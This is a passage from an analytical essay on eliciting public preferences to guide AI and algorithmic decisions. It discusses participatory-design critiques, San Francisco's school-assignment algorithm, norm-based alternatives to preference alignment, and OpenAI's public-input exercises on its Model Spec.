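| Communication | One way, from respondent to researcher |
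| Elicitation | One short session, seldom with more than one method |
| Conflict resolution | Researchers turn disagreement into statistics without discussing it |
| Feedback | Respondents rarely see the results or comment on them |
| Empowerment | What respondents gain is often unclear |
| Evaluation | Outsiders often lack the materials to check the work |

Of the 44 papers, 38 did not report testing their study materials before the survey began. Tahaei and colleagues place surveys on the fourth of eight rungs in Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation". Arnstein called that rung "consultation" and considered it a legitimate step, but insufficient if nothing follows it.

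Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, report that Feffer and colleagues concluded that many projects described as participatory only develop computational methods for eliciting preferences and don't treat participants as co-designers. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from 80 papers on participatory AI and interviews with 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about particular details and left the key decisions to the researchers.

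The axes help to explain why the food donation study seems more participatory than the Moral Machine, although it involved only 23 people. Participants in the food donation study saw the models that researchers had learned from their answers and could reject them. The Moral Machine collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, but Tahaei and colleagues note that most came from North America, Europe and parts of South America.

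Doing well on the axes doesn't make a project's decisions right, because a group can follow an excellent procedure and still adopt an unjust rule. The axes can also conflict, since a sample large enough to represent a country is too large for everyone to discuss their disagreements. The axes are more useful for finding what a project lacks than for certifying it as legitimate. In a talk at the University of Maryland, *AI Alignment through Participation and Evaluation*, Feffer (2026) argued that existing participatory mechanisms can't guarantee alignment. Elections can't guarantee good government either, so the lack of a guarantee is a weak reason to reject a mechanism.

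### When everyone gets their first choice

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, examined the matching algorithm that San Francisco's school district began using in 2011 to assign pupils based on families' preferences. Families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked. Schools gave priority to some children, such as the younger siblings of current pupils, and a lottery broke the remaining ties. The algorithm then satisfied the rankings as far as the number of places allowed.

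The district wanted diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools. Instead, segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system. From policy documents and interviews with parents, Robertson and Salehi identified three assumptions behind the original system: that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences capture all their relevant values and needs, and that some way of aggregating them shows what is best for the group.

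The interviews cast doubt on the first assumption. Parents spent many hours on school tours and disorganised websites, and relied on advice from people they knew. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few "best" schools, which often had more white and well-off pupils. A family's ranking therefore partly reflected its social circle and how much time it had for research. Many parents still defended their final list as the best reflection of their child's interests.

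The second assumption fails when circumstances limit what a family can choose. Parents without a car or a school bus may rank a nearby school first because their child can't get to a better one. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, with places protected for local children. Parents could not express that demand by ranking the existing schools, just as respondents forced to choose between two patients cannot express a wish for equal treatment.

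A hypothetical district with one well-funded school and one neglected school tests the third assumption. Families near the neglected school have no transport, so they rank it first, and everyone else ranks the well-funded one first. The algorithm gives every child their first choice, as intended, but the children with the fewest resources still attend the worse school. Robertson and Salehi report that San Francisco's schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice. San Francisco gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most of them got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

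This is a strong argument that satisfying preferences is not enough for justice. It is a weaker argument for giving preferences less influence in a system's decisions, because the alternative might be no fairer. Most US districts assign pupils by address, which carries housing segregation into the schools. The case study also can't show how San Francisco's schools would have developed under a different system. The rankings still contained useful information, since a school that families avoid whenever they can reach another one probably needs help.

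The argument applies only partly to moral surveys. San Francisco's parents were choosing for their own children, whereas respondents in a kidney survey judge how to treat strangers and can favour a fairer distribution. But designers fix the options in both cases. A choice between two patients doesn't let anyone propose spending money on finding more donors, and asking people to compare two chatbot answers assumes that somebody should be using a chatbot. In workshops described in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), some participants designed interfaces that would prompt people to consider whether to use a language model at all.

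Robertson and Salehi still think elicitation can build trust among people with roughly equal power and resources, and cite the food donation study as an example. For schools, they suggest letting families assign weights to factors such as distance and language programmes, give their views on the priority rules, and deliberate together. Preferences about a rule are better informed when people can see its likely results, and Robertson and Salehi want families to have tools for this. In 2014, a doctoral student's simulations showed the district that ranking local children above those from under-served neighbourhoods would hinder equal access, and policymakers rejected the proposal.

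### Should systems follow norms instead?

A student with an essay due tomorrow may prefer a chatbot that writes it, but a good tutor would make the student do the work. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, not the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes the same view, holding a tutor to the professional ethics of teaching and a mediator to standards of fairness and impartiality.

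Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject four common ideas: that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. The part of their argument that concerns elicitation can be set out like this:

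1. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and the result depends on the context.
2. A utility function leaves out those reasons and puts values on one scale even when a person can't compare them.
3. Fitted preferences are therefore an unsuitable goal for a system that people use in many contexts.
4. People with different values can still agree on norms for a particular role.
5. So AI systems should follow the norms that people agree on for each role.

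There is good evidence that people construct their preferences when asked about them, since their stated values can shift after a ten-minute conversation. But constructed preferences needn't be arbitrary. When respondents compared the same pairs of kidney patients repeatedly, they mostly gave their usual answers, even for controversial pairs.

The second premise counts more against simple models than against asking people what they prefer. Flanigan and Si's model can represent someone torn between two priorities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend models with several objectives or with options that can't be ranked. Such models still don't record why a consideration matters to someone, so part of the objection remains.

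Whether the third premise holds depends on what the system is for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Allocating kidneys is narrow enough, but people hesitated in most of Keswani and colleagues' interviews, which suggests that some aren't willing to make those trade-offs.

The fourth premise is the weakest. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* calls apparent agreement on values such as truthfulness an "illusion of consensus", because people mean different things by the word. A norm that chatbots must be truthful would hide the same disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards. But if agreement must be unanimous, one group can block a norm and leave the developer's default in place. If a majority is enough,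 some people will live under norms they rejected, which is Caputo's concern about Collective Constitutional AI.

People can agree on norms more easily for a role that already has rules. Doctors and teachers work under professional codes that people with very different values accept. A general-purpose assistant has no such code, and it may act as a tutor, a friend and a legal adviser within an hour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues aim to develop a research agenda rather than prove any single thesis decisively, and they leave open, among other problems, how people could agree on norms for such an assistant.

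Even if systems should follow norms, designers have to ask people which norms they accept. *Positive Alignment* treats preferences as data for finding these norms, not as the target. Designers would ask "What should a tutor do when a student asks for a finished essay?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" A respondent could want the essay and still think a tutor should refuse to write it.

A system can also use norms and preferences for different purposes. A hospital could forbid the use of race in allocating kidneys, whatever respondents think, then use their preferences to choose between patients whom its rules treat as equal. Preferences would then influence decisions within limits that a majority of respondents couldn't remove, though someone would have to set those limits and answer for them.

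### The case for asking many people

Elicitation can reach far more people than workshops can. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) notes that research on participation has focused on small, single-application projects, while foundation models, the large models on which many products are built, operate on a much larger scale. The food donation project worked with its few participants for a year, while Meta collected comparisons of chatbot answers from thousands of people.

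Workshops have selection problems of their own. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 people who run participatory projects. The interviewees relied heavily on existing relationships to recruit participants, and found it harder to involve people whom a system affects indirectly than people who use it. One interviewee, discussing a diagnostic tool, said they were "nowhere near having patients participate". A survey, by contrast, can draw a random sample of patients, including those with no connection to the organisers.

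Outsiders can also use recorded answers to challenge the people who collected them. Bigman and Gray could dispute what the Moral Machine's results meant, and other researchers could find a preference for longer answers in the PRISM ratings. A workshop's agreed recommendation is harder to re-examine if nobody recorded how the group reached it. But outsiders can re-examine recorded answers only if they are published. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, only four included their data, nine offered it on request, and 16 provided no additional materials.

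Elicitation can limit developers' discretion too, if it covers the decisions they usually make alone. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, tested this with a model that predicts whether someone in the US has public health coverage. They looked at four design decisions:

- which groups of people to leave out of the data
- which features to exclude, such as race or sex
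- how to process income
- whether to use a simple or a complex model

Together, these decisions allow 16,352 different models. With four more decisions about how to evaluate a model, such as which definition of fairness to use, there are 784,896 combinations.

The researchers explained the decisions in plain language on a citizen science website and asked visitors what they would choose. They then ruled out options that a large majority found unacceptable. Because every decision combines with all the others, rejecting one of two options for a single decision eliminates half of the models.

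Some of the participants' choices were better than common professional practice. In an earlier review of 280 experiments on fairness in machine learning, Simson and colleagues found that researchers often took harmful shortcuts, such as removing members of ethnic minorities from the data. Public input could rule out such a shortcut before anyone builds the model. Bachmann and colleagues warn that it is difficult to ask non-experts about technical decisions, but this study suggests that it can work when the decision involves a moral choice that researchers can explain in plain words. Such studies are unusual. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 80 participatory projects in which only 10% involved people in tasks such as choosing a model or its features.

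Robertson and Salehi's objection still applies, because the researchers chose which decisions to open to the public and which options to offer. The participants came from around the world, although the model concerned people in the US. This adds perspectives, but someone in another country has a weaker claim to decide how a US health agency treats people there. The study was also a demonstration, so no agency had to accept a model that the public preferred but its staff did not.

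### Have organisations acted on the answers?

The US transplant network has based decisions on elicited preferences, at least in part. It introduced its points score for lungs after asking people which factors should count most. Work on the kidney score stopped in 2025, even though more people had taken part in that exercise. Taking part gave people influence over the network's deliberations, but it didn't entitle them to a particular result or guarantee that there would be one.

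OpenAI first sought public input by funding outside experiments through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), these ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising issues. The company later asked people about its Model Spec, which defines how its models should behave. When it released a major update in February 2025 (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025), it was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

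OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), put agreement at 80% and said that participants were originally from more than 50 countries and that the changes included guidelines on political content. OpenAI also published the data, so others can check its conclusions.

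This is direct evidence that a leading developer changed its rules after asking the public, but weaker evidence that the public controls those rules. OpenAI wrote the document that it compared with people's views, and it decided which disagreements justified a change. An overall agreement figure of 80% also gives little information about who disagreed. Everyone might accept four-fifths of the rules, or a fifth of the public might reject nearly all of them, and the second case would be a much more serious objection. Changes to the Model Spec also help users only if the models follow them.

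Some researchers would keep such exercises advisory. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences, and that AI-assisted elicitation is useful for discovering possible agreement but dangerous for making binding decisions. This caution is reasonable because a thousand paid respondents can't be voted out or made to explain themselves, while a company or an agency can at least be asked for its reasons. But if the input is only advisory, a developer can adopt the suggestions it already liked and ignore the rest.

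A developer could reduce that risk without making the survey binding. Before collecting answers, it could commit to either adopting every change that a majority of a specified size supports or publishing its reasons for refusing. It could then show the respondents how the revised model handles the cases they had disagreed about, and ask whether this was the change they wanted.
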